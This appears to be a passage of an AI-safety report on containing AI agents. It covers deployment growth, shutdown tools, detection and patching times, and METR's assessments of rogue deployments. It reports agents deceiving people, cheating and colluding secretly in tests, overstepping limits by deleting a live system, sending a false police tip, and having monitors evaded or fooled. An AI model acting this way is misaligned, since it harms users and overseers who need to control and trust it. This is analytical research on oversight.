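METR's figure is in human working time, though, and an agent five times as fast as a person would do 3.5 hours of human work in a 42-minute turn. The longest turns were therefore fairly close to the measured limit, but the typical turn was far below it.

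Much of the lag has ordinary causes. People often want only small tasks done, and they turn off approval prompts gradually as they come to trust the agent. If an agent succeeds at only half of its long tasks, the user has to check the results, which can take longer than the agent saved. Software is relatively easy to check because users can run it, but in law or medicine, checking may take as much expertise as doing the work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

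The longest agent turns grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that capability alone did not determine how long agents ran. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

The lag gives defenders some time, but it can shrink without a new model when users change a setting or attempt bigger jobs. A developer that reassesses containment only when it releases a model could miss a large increase in autonomy.

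### How many agents are running

By March 2026, Codex had more than two million weekly users, according to the encyclopedia article *OpenAI Codex (AI agent)*. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. Growth was fastest among people who aren't software developers. OpenAI reports that this group had 137 times as many individual users in early June as in August 2025. The multiple is that large mostly because there were so few to begin with. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

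No company can produce such figures for agents that people run themselves. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer and can act through that person's email and messaging accounts. By the end of January 2026, it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the website that hosts its code. This shows that an agent with broad access to personal accounts can become popular within weeks. But a star is closer to a bookmark than an installation, so the count doesn't show how many copies are running, nor does it show what those copies can reach.

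Another approach is to estimate how many agents the world's chips could run. Li, of the research group Epoch AI, did this in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* by combining chip sales with an index of how well each type of chip serves agents. Li estimates that this capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. Raw computing power grew only 2.6 times over the same period.

Agent capacity can grow faster than computing power because agents use chips differently from chatbots. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* explains that an agent makes many requests, each of which repeats much of the earlier conversation. A chip that keeps that conversation in memory avoids processing it again, so capacity depends on memory as well as speed. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, measures this capacity by replaying real coding sessions on a machine to find how many agents it can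 serve at once without becoming unacceptably slow.

A simplified fleet of chips shows how the two growth rates can differ. Suppose each new chip has four times the computing power of an old one but can serve nine times as many agents:

| | Chips | Computing power | Agents it can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 100 old | 100 | 1,000 |
| Added during the year | 40 new | 160 | 3,600 |
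| End of the year | 140 | 260 | 4,600 |

The fleet has 2.6 times the computing power and 4.6 times the agent capacity, although it has only 40% more chips.

The absolute number of agents is much less certain than the growth rate, because it depends on which model they run. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) projected chip production through 2027 from shipments of the memory that the chips need, then multiplied by the number of agents per chip. They estimated that agents running the most capable models could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times as many as an employee, so this is equivalent to roughly 33 to 167 million agents. With the cheaper model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

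Computing capacity sets only an upper limit on the number of agents in use, because companies also need chips to train models and answer chat messages, and some chips are waiting for a data center to house them. Li and Bye are unsure whether demand will grow fast enough to use the supply. Demand is growing much faster than that in some places. The value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, measured in dollars at list prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. A year at that pace would multiply it by 4,096, so the pace can't continue for long. The value also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if they run no more agents.

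### What changes outside the laboratory

A prototype usually starts each test with a fresh machine and whatever passwords the researchers chose, whereas a deployed agent can accumulate access from one job to the next. In 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped on its own, it was asking for missing credentials or access. If the user supplies a permanent password for one job and nobody cancels it, the agent still has it during every later job. A test with the original permissions would then miss what the agent can do with the added access.

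Deployed agents also read material that neither the user nor the developer wrote. An agent that sorts email has to open messages from strangers, any of which may contain hidden instructions. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users use skills, which are shareable instructions for complex workflows. Sharing saves work, but a bad instruction in a popular skill could reach thousands of agents.

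Some of that outside material comes from other agents. Morris II and ClawWorm used this route in experiments, and OpenAI's agents found one another without anyone intending it. A laboratory can test two agents together, but not every combination of products, permissions and instructions that might occur on the internet.

A prototype has one version, while users of an agent like OpenClaw may be running dozens. Each user can combine a different release of the harness with a different model and set of add-ons. A fix for a flaw in the harness protects only those who install it, and testing the newest release reveals little about the other versions.

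People come to depend on the agents they use. By June 2026, about 98% of OpenAI's employees used Codex, up from roughly 40% the previous August, according to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web. The median researcher there generated more than 50 times as many output tokens a month as in November 2025. Turning off Codex would disrupt much of the company's work, while turning off a prototype would only set people back an afternoon.

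The more a company depends on its agents, the surer it has to be that an alarm is real before it shuts them down. Suppose an escape would do 100 times as much damage as a day without agents. Shutting down for the day is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real. If growing dependence makes a day without agents 20 times as damaging, the threshold rises to 20%, and the company would rationally ignore alarms it once would have acted on. Being able to stop one agent without stopping the rest would keep the threshold low.

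### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents and found that the teams were mostly less safe, even though a team has more agents that could notice a problem.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. Even a perfect program that kept to the budget would miss half of the cases.

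A single agent did the whole job in one condition. In the other, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. In a second task, a program had to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, and the score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored:

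| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

On the sepsis task, a 59-point gap means about 17 more missed cases out of 28. The same model had the smallest gap on the news task, so a company can't infer from one good result that its teams are safe on other work.

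Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coding agent kept to its own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did discover it. Across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had taken these three steps, the difference was four points and no longer statistically significant.

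This is good evidence for the explanation, though not proof. The researchers didn't assign those three behaviors at random, and they relied on another Claude model to identify them in the transcripts. On the news task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Most of the obvious remedies did not reliably help. Letting the agents talk in a group chat had mixed results, and so did having them review one another's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to edit any file. On the sepsis task, this brought every model's team back to roughly the level of a single agent. The recovery was less complete for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

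The remedy conflicts with one of the main ways to limit the damage an agent can do, which is to give it narrow permissions. In the experiment, agents that stayed within their assignments let a dangerous program through, and the solution was to give one agent, the safety lead, wider access. If an attacker's hidden instruction reached that agent, the attacker could use it to change the other agents' work. A company could instead let the safety lead read every file and stop a release, but not edit other agents' work, though the experiment didn't test that arrangement.

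The tasks also forced a choice between two stated goals. All five models were Claude models. The agents weren't escaping or disobeying anyone. Diffusion of responsibility might help explain why so few of OpenAI's agents considered alerting a human in July, but those agents were also encouraging one another to cheat, which is a different problem.

### Counting misbehavior in ordinary use

The rate of serious incidents per run would help compare the danger of ordinary use with that of tests, but public reports rarely give both the number of incidents and the number of runs. Anthropic's October account included cases from its internal use of Claude but not the total number of tasks. Codex and Claude Code users publish stories of agents deleting files or ignoring instructions, but nobody knows how many similar cases go unpublished.

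The number of public reports of agent misbehavior depends on how often people use agents and how many cases they publish, as well as on how the agents behave. Suppose an agent seriously misbehaves in one of every 100,000 sessions, and users notice and publish 2% of those cases. Ten million sessions would produce 100 cases and two public reports. If the subject becomes fashionable and users publish 10%, there would be ten reports. If the number of sessions also grows fivefold, there would be 50. Someone who counted only the reports could conclude that misbehavior had increased 25-fold, although the rate per session hadn't changed.

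Reports can also undercount incidents. A company may keep an embarrassing incident private, and a user can't report a data theft that nobody detected. There would also be fewer reports if agents got better at hiding their mistakes.

Interruptions are measured as a share of all turns, so we can estimate how often each cause occurs. If users interrupt 5% to 9% of Claude Code turns, and 17% of interruptions happen because the agent is slow, hanging or excessive, those problems lead to interruptions in roughly 1% of turns. But almost none of these are containment failures. An interruption counts the same whether a program was hanging or an agent was copying a customer database, and the user might not interrupt the copying at all.

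Surveys avoid some of these problems because people can report what happened to them even if they don't know the cause. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists polls from June and September 2026 that found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is evidence against a large, sudden increase in harm, but a poll would easily miss something that affected one adult in 10,000, and the polls were only three months apart.

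### Where deployment helps

People can also contain deployed agents in ways that laboratory tests often leave out. A test of dangerous capabilities may give an agent every tool it could use. A customer service agent needs far fewer, and its owner can remove the rest. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but in a sample of nearly a million, that is about 8,000 actions.

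Developers also see far more behavior in use than they could produce in tests. Anthropic learned from its records that users move from approving an agent's actions to interrupting it. It advises governments not to require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That seems right for routine steps, but requiring approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo would interrupt people much less often, and they might still read the requests.

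How much of an agent's activity a developer can see depends on the product. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end. For agents that customers build on its models, it has no reliable way to connect one request to the next, so it analyzed each tool call separately. A theft carried out in harmless-looking steps could go unnoticed in such records, and perhaps only the customer can see the whole sequence. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began publishing measures of how well it oversees its internal agents and said it planned to let outside evaluators verify the measures.

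Wide use also reveals failures sooner. A flaw that causes trouble in one run out of 100,000 will appear about once every 100 days in a product with 1,000 runs a day, but about ten times on the first day in a product with a million runs a day. The developer of a hosted product can then fix the harness for all users at once.

The larger product still has more failures before the developer fixes the flaw. If the developer notices the first failure immediately but takes a week to fix the flaw, the small product will probably have no further failures in that week, while the large one will have about 70. The large product reaches the small one's weekly total of 7,000 runs in about ten minutes, so its developer would have to notice and fix the flaw within that time to keep the expected number of failures as low.

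## How quickly defenders detect, patch and shut down

Companies typically take about two weeks to notice an intruder and more than a month to install an important patch. These figures come from yearly reports on attacks by people. The newest reports cover 2025, before the agent incidents of summer 2026, so they show how fast defenders were when most attackers relied little on AI.

### Noticing an intruder

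Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures dwell time in the break-ins it investigates for clients. Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's arrival and detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for both espionage and cases involving North Korean IT workers. Intrusions that used Brickstorm, a back door often planted on network equipment, lasted 393 days on average.

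The 14-day figure only counts time up to detection, so it leaves out the time it takes to remove the intruder. It also leaves out intrusions that nobody found, which makes it too low, and intrusions at companies that never called Mandiant, which could bias it either way.

Victims detect some break-ins quickly because the attackers announce them to demand a ransom. Attackers revealed the break-in in 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases. An agent that breaks in only to use computing power has no such reason to reveal itself, so espionage may be the better comparison, although a large model's processor use could expose it sooner.

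That choice greatly changes the removal threshold. If an intruder is equally likely to be found at any moment, a 14-day median means an average of about 20 days, and the agent in the earlier worked example could grow if at least one machine in 160 were suitable. With a 122-day median, one in 1,400 would be enough.

Companies are getting better at spotting intruders themselves. They found the first evidence in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43% the year before. But they have less time to act on a minor alarm. Criminals who break into a network often hand it over to a second group, and the median time before that group had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The time fell because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in, not because the second group hacks faster. Staff who leave a routine malware alert until morning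 may therefore find a much more serious attack under way.

### Patching before an attack

As part of its yearly study of data breaches, Verizon tracks how quickly organizations fix vulnerabilities that CISA lists as already used by attackers. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organizations in the study fully fixed only 26% of these vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

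"Fully" is a strict standard, since a company that patched 999 of its 1,000 vulnerable servers would not meet it. The strictness makes sense for containment because an intruder may need only the one server left unpatched. Most of the flaws were never fully fixed, so the 43 days can't be the median for all of them. The figure presumably leaves out flaws that stayed open or counts each machine separately.

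These numbers are based partly on more than a billion patching records from the security company Qualys (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Such records normally include only machines that their owners scan for flaws. They mostly leave out forgotten servers and home devices, whose owners probably patch more slowly, if at all.

Attackers often exploit a flaw before its patch is released. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at an estimated −7 days, so on average attacks began a week before the patch came out. This mean can't quite establish Kutscher's conclusion that exploitation before a patch is now routine. If attackers exploited four flaws three days after the patch and a fifth 47 days before it, the mean would also be −7 days, though four of the five attacks came after the patch. The figure also doesn't cover the many flaws that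 nobody exploits.

Verizon found that exploiting vulnerabilities had become the most common way into a network, for the first time in its report's nearly 20-year history. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI, but expected new AI models to make the problem worse. Mandiant likewise attributes the vast majority of breaches to ordinary human and organizational failures, and does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused them.

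### Response times when the intruder was an agent

AISI stopped its July test within about an hour of the alert, which is very fast. But the agents' unsanctioned actions had begun three days before the alert, so the response took only about 1% of the time between the first of those actions and the shutdown. Monitoring the test as it ran might have gained days, compared with half an hour from halving the response time.

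Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. They had marked the tip as spam, so the delay did little damage, but it shows how long a single harmful act can go unnoticed when it looks like ordinary use of a website.

| Case | Before anyone noticed | From notice to containment |
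|---|---|---|
| AISI's test, July 2026 | About 3 days | About 1 hour |
| OpenAI's package server, June 2026 | About 1 day | About 9 days, and agents were back online 2 days later |
| False police tip, July 2026 | About 2 months, including reporting | Nothing left to stop |
| Anthropic's earliest known incident, January 2026 | About 7 months | Nothing left to stop |
| Typical intrusion in 2025 (Mandiant) | 14 days | Not measured |

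OpenAI detected the problem fastest but took the longest to contain it, because the staff on call didn't think they needed to stop the test. Reporting only the detection time would make its response look like a success.

Somebody eventually found all of these cases, so we can't use them to estimate the average delay for agents. Quick detection also doesn't always help. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from December 2025 in which Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. People tend to notice an outage at once, but switching off the agent at that point doesn't restore the system.

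### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of preparation beforehand. The security firm Calif had found one of the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, had independently found both. OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others then helped the maintainers prepare protections. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers using AI took two weeks to turn a two-year-old bug, which had stumped human developers, into working exploits.

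OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). If so, attackers found them soon afterward. According to Arghire (2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), the first attempts came on October 17, four days before the fixes, and mass activity began shortly after the fixes were released. By October 22, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked yet (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

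Fast patching can't explain why. On October 22, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about one million on a fixed version, so roughly 2% had the fix (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). At Verizon's median pace, only half of the owners would have finished patching by December 3. Some can't finish at all, because version 8.1 and anything older have no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*.

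Most of the early attacks failed because of an older protection called address space layout randomization, which puts a program's data at unpredictable places in memory. Attacks that worked on a researcher's machine failed on a normally configured server. Operating systems generally turn this protection on by default, so it also helped owners who had done nothing.

The protection delayed attackers, but probably not for long. Greig reports that the security company VulnCheck had already built an exploit that got around it. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped most of WannaCry's spread, warned that several attackers probably had lists of vulnerable servers ready in case a reliable exploit became available.

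On October 26, there was still no mass exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one laboratory recorded more than 50,000 attack requests, with the busiest hour that same morning. Another researcher recorded 35 successful attacks, all on decoy servers the researcher had deliberately made easy to exploit. Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, had each reported a real victim and then withdrawn the claim.

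The lack of confirmed victims was encouraging but rather weak evidence, because only nine days had passed since the first known attempt and the median intrusion in Mandiant's data takes 14 days to detect. A careful attacker who broke in on October 20 could easily still have been undetected.

On December 3, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The reaction caused disruption, including outages at banks in Japan. Whether that disruption was justified depends on how much of the lack of attacks was due to the precautions rather than memory randomization, which would have been in place anyway.

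The 41 million figure is the worrying one for a self-copying agent. A reliable exploit in that first week would have given it access to a very large number of machines at once, although few web servers have the hardware to run a large model.

### Which off switch works on which agent

An agent needs a model, a machine to run on, a network connection and usually some accounts. Each of the main shutdown tools takes away one or more of these:

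| Tool | Agents it stops | Agents it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing access to a closed model | Those that call the developer's computers | Those with their own copy of a model |
| Cancelling passwords and keys | Those that work through known accounts | Those with other logins, or that need none |
| Isolating a machine or network | Those running inside it | Copies elsewhere |
| Checks by cloud providers | Those that rent computers or call hosted models | Those on hijacked or private machines |
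| Coordinated takedown | Those that share a server, website or supplier | Copies that need nothing from outside |

Withdrawing access to the model is the quickest and most complete of these measures, but someone has to decide to do it. In July, OpenAI's agents operated for days because nobody at the company understood what the agents were doing, even though OpenAI could have switched off their models at any time.

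Cancelling credentials is hard because a company may not know everyone who holds them. Kutscher describes attackers who break into a software supplier, steal its long-lasting access keys and use them to enter its customers' systems. A customer that changes all its passwords can still miss a key that a supplier has held for years. Agents collect similar credentials as they move from job to job, so before an emergency happens, a company needs a list of the credentials it has given each agent.

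Isolation depends on controls that the agent can't reach. In the Toronto worm experiment, these were on the physical servers that hosted the virtual machines. Mandiant reports that criminals increasingly attack this layer, because whoever controls it can shut down or encrypt every virtual machine on the server. Mandiant recommends the strictest access limits for the systems that manage this layer, and separate recovery systems that keep working if an attacker takes over the main network.

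Cloud providers may be best placed to notice an agent that its owner has lost track of. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts and concluded that the most reliable place to look is the traffic going to companies that host AI models. The most capable models run at a small number of providers, and an agent that uses one has to contact its provider at every step. Unusual bills and purchases of computing power could also be clues. One difficulty is that the companies that can see this traffic are mostly not the ones watching for AI safety problems. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their methods on a real case.

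Takedowns require several organizations to act together. After its July incident, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had contacted. That cleanup involved one cooperative company and a handful of accounts. The Conficker Working Group had to deal with more than 100 countries, and it never got the infected machines cleaned.

### What remains for an open-weight model

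A copy that runs its own model needs nothing from outside, so defenders have to disable every copy, as Air and colleagues point out. The first tool in the table is useless against such a copy, and it produces none of the provider traffic that Bollinger and colleagues want to watch. They concede that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to private machines.

The other tools still have some effect. Owners can patch the security holes the agent uses, isolate machines where they find it and change the passwords it has stolen. Cloud providers can check who is renting graphics processors and what an unfamiliar program is doing on them. These checks could matter a lot for now, because the models that replicated reliably needed expensive processors, many of which are in data centers. They will matter less if smaller models learn to replicate reliably on household devices.

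A partial takedown delays an AI's spread. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and their number doubles every week. Cloud providers find and remove 900 of them in a day, but the other 100 are on private machines. At the same growth rate, there are 1,000 copies again after about 23 days. Defenders would have to remove half of the copies every week, indefinitely, just to hold the number steady.

Defenders can also struggle to tell whether they have fully removed an intruder. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, but the intrusions in Mandiant's Brickstorm cases went unnoticed for more than a year. After that long, the records of how the intruder got in and where it went first are often gone, so investigators can't say with confidence that they have found every foothold.

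Michael Vermeer's 2025 RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three things governments could do if all of this failed. They could detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics over a wide area. They could shut down the internet worldwide. Or they could release specialized AI programs to hunt down the rogue AI or compete with it for computers.

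The three last-resort measures against a rogue AI all have severe drawbacks. A nuclear electromagnetic pulse strong enough to disable data centers would also damage the power grids that hospitals and water supplies depend on, and another nuclear power might mistake the detonation for an attack. The pulse might also fail to disable shielded equipment. A global internet shutdown would require a vast number of independent networks to cooperate. It would cut off payments, supply chains and the defenders' own communications, while copies of the AI would keep running on machines that still had power. A program built to spread and fight another AI could itself get out of control. These measures make sense only against a threat that is already catastrophic, and a government would have to be very sure the threat was that severe before using a pulse or an internet shutdown.

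### Whether AI helps defenders or attackers more

The PHP case is good evidence that AI can help defenders. They can inspect a program before attackers know where to look, keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, and then publish a single fix that permanently removes the flaw from every machine that installs it. If AI can search all important software this way, attackers could eventually have few easy flaws left to find, at least in programs that someone still maintains.

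Finding a flaw now takes much less work than fixing it. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that people now receive more reports of flaws than they can handle. It cites the closure of overloaded bug-bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report flaws, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool. It also cites Verizon's finding that the median organization had about 50% more critical vulnerabilities to deal with than a year earlier.

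If attackers need 30 days after a flaw's publication to build a working attack and a company needs 43 days to patch, the company is exposed for 13 days. If AI halves both times, the exposure falls to 6.5 days, but if it halves only the attackers' time, the exposure rises to 28 days. Equal progress on both sides would therefore favor the defender, but patching got slower in 2025. Much of the delay comes from testing updates and scheduling downtime, which a better bug-finding model doesn't speed up.

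Attackers also need only one way in. A company that patches 99% of its 1,000 servers still leaves ten open to attack. Old systems are harder to protect, since the owner of a server running PHP 8.1 can't get an official fix however quickly AI finds the flaw.

The evidence so far suggests that AI helps defenders most with software that has active maintainers and owners who install updates, and helps attackers most with all other software. A self-copying agent can run on neglected servers and, if enough of them are available, doesn't need to break into a well-run bank. The growth condition therefore depends heavily on the owners who patch last.

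A company trying to contain its own agents is in a better position, because it controls the machines, the credentials and often access to the model. It can decide which of its systems an agent may reach and exclude the old ones. The delays in the AI incidents came mostly from failing to notice or understand what the agents were doing, and a company can shorten those delays without waiting for millions of other people to install a patch.

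## Expert assessments and forecasts of loss of containment

A company can shut down its own agents quickly only if it knows what they are doing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examines whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could already start a rogue deployment. A rogue deployment is a group of agents operating on its own that no person has approved or even knows about.

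Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored its agents. METR assessed each company's internal use of AI as a whole, because an agent can do harm inside a company before it is released to the public. Risk assessments usually judge one model at the time of its public release.

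### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes METR's evidence on agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

METR assessed means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. On one benchmark, they recreated complex programs without seeing the source code. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do, the skills a hidden group of agents would need most.

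METR drew its evidence on motive mostly from real incidents and from cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehavior. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has less reason to keep a secret operation going for months.

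To assess opportunity, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks that with access they would have caught the plan almost immediately. The best models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for them.

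That conclusion could stop being true if models learn to plan without writing their reasoning down, or if their written reasoning misleads the monitor. Something like the second has already happened. In Anthropic's retrospective test, a monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning treated everything as simulated.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR did not publish a probability to accompany "plausibly".

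The companies had some influence over what METR published. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a company with less flattering results did so. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on its earlier agreements.

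### A forecast for the coming months

METR also predicted in May that, because capabilities were advancing rapidly, the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would increase "substantially in the coming months". It gave no number or date, so the forecast is hard to score. A fair test would be whether a rogue deployment could survive a more determined search than one in March could have.

The attack on Hugging Face in July is the obvious comparison for this forecast. It showed far more cooperation between agents than the public had seen before, and the agents got back online two days after OpenAI thought it had closed their routes. But OpenAI had started the agents itself, and they were collaborating secretly inside authorized tests, which only partly fits what METR means by a rogue deployment. The incident also doesn't show how long the agents could have survived against people who understood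 what the agents were doing.

The incident should therefore raise confidence in the forecast only a little. Suppose someone in May gave the forecast a 50% chance of being right. Suppose also that an incident like July's was 60% likely if robustness was rising and 40% likely if it wasn't, since faulty tests and careless monitoring could produce one either way. Seeing the incident would then raise that person's confidence from 50% to 60%. The four cases in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) are even weaker evidence, because a misconfigured test had connected the agents to the internet.

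The premise that capabilities were advancing rapidly has better support. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR thought this was roughly in line with the existing trend. Mythos 5 still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it prioritized information poorly. Those failures resemble the weaknesses in judgment that limited rogue deployments in March. By November, Kinniment and colleagues described capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

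Capability has grown as METR expected, but public evidence doesn't show how much more robust a rogue deployment would now be. METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company assessment in late 2026, which would be a much better test of its forecast than waiting for another incident.

### Low risk because of limited capability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It first claims that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then claims that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if such misalignment existed.

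Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less trust in Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

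This is a reassuring conclusion with a short shelf life. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model that can act covertly, that tries to, and that gets past the safeguards. With made-up chances for each:

| Situation | Can act covertly | Tries | Gets past safeguards | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | 2% | 10% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Capability grows, nothing else changes | 80% | 10% | 30% | 2.4% |
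| Capability grows and the model evades monitors better | 80% | 10% | 60% | 4.8% |
| Capability grows, alignment and safeguards improve | 80% | 2% | 10% | 0.16% |

In the first row, the developer can be quite bad at alignment and monitoring and still have a low risk. When capability grows, the risk rises fortyfold without anyone making a new mistake. In the last row, alignment is five times as good and the safeguards are three times as good, but the risk is nearly three times that in the first row. The third row may be more realistic than the second, because the skills that let a model act covertly could also help it fool the monitors.

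A developer may not notice when it moves from the first row to one of the others. METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities with the tasks it used, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. Anthropic says its own argument is limited, partly because models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and because capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk from automating AI research, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

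Faster progress also shortens the time for which limited capability can keep a model safe. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated a speedup of 1.9 times from Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. If a model needed another year of progress at the old pace to become dangerous, that year would shrink to about six months at the first rate or nine at the second, leaving much less time to plan new safeguards.

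### What the assessors could see

METR had very different access for its three assessments:

| Assessment | What METR could examine | What the companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February to March | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public information | Leave silently or redact their own information |
| Anthropic's misalignment argument, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact the review (Anthropic did neither) |
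| AI research at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Redact non-public information |

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. For the assessment of AI research, by contrast, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had persuaded METR, to keep confidential information from other developers. Outsiders can examine the reasoning in the October review more easily, but it is based on much less evidence.

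Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to set safety standards. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on it. Companies' safety claims are also too vague for an outsider to prove or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can disagree with their judgment and tell which evaluators are competent.

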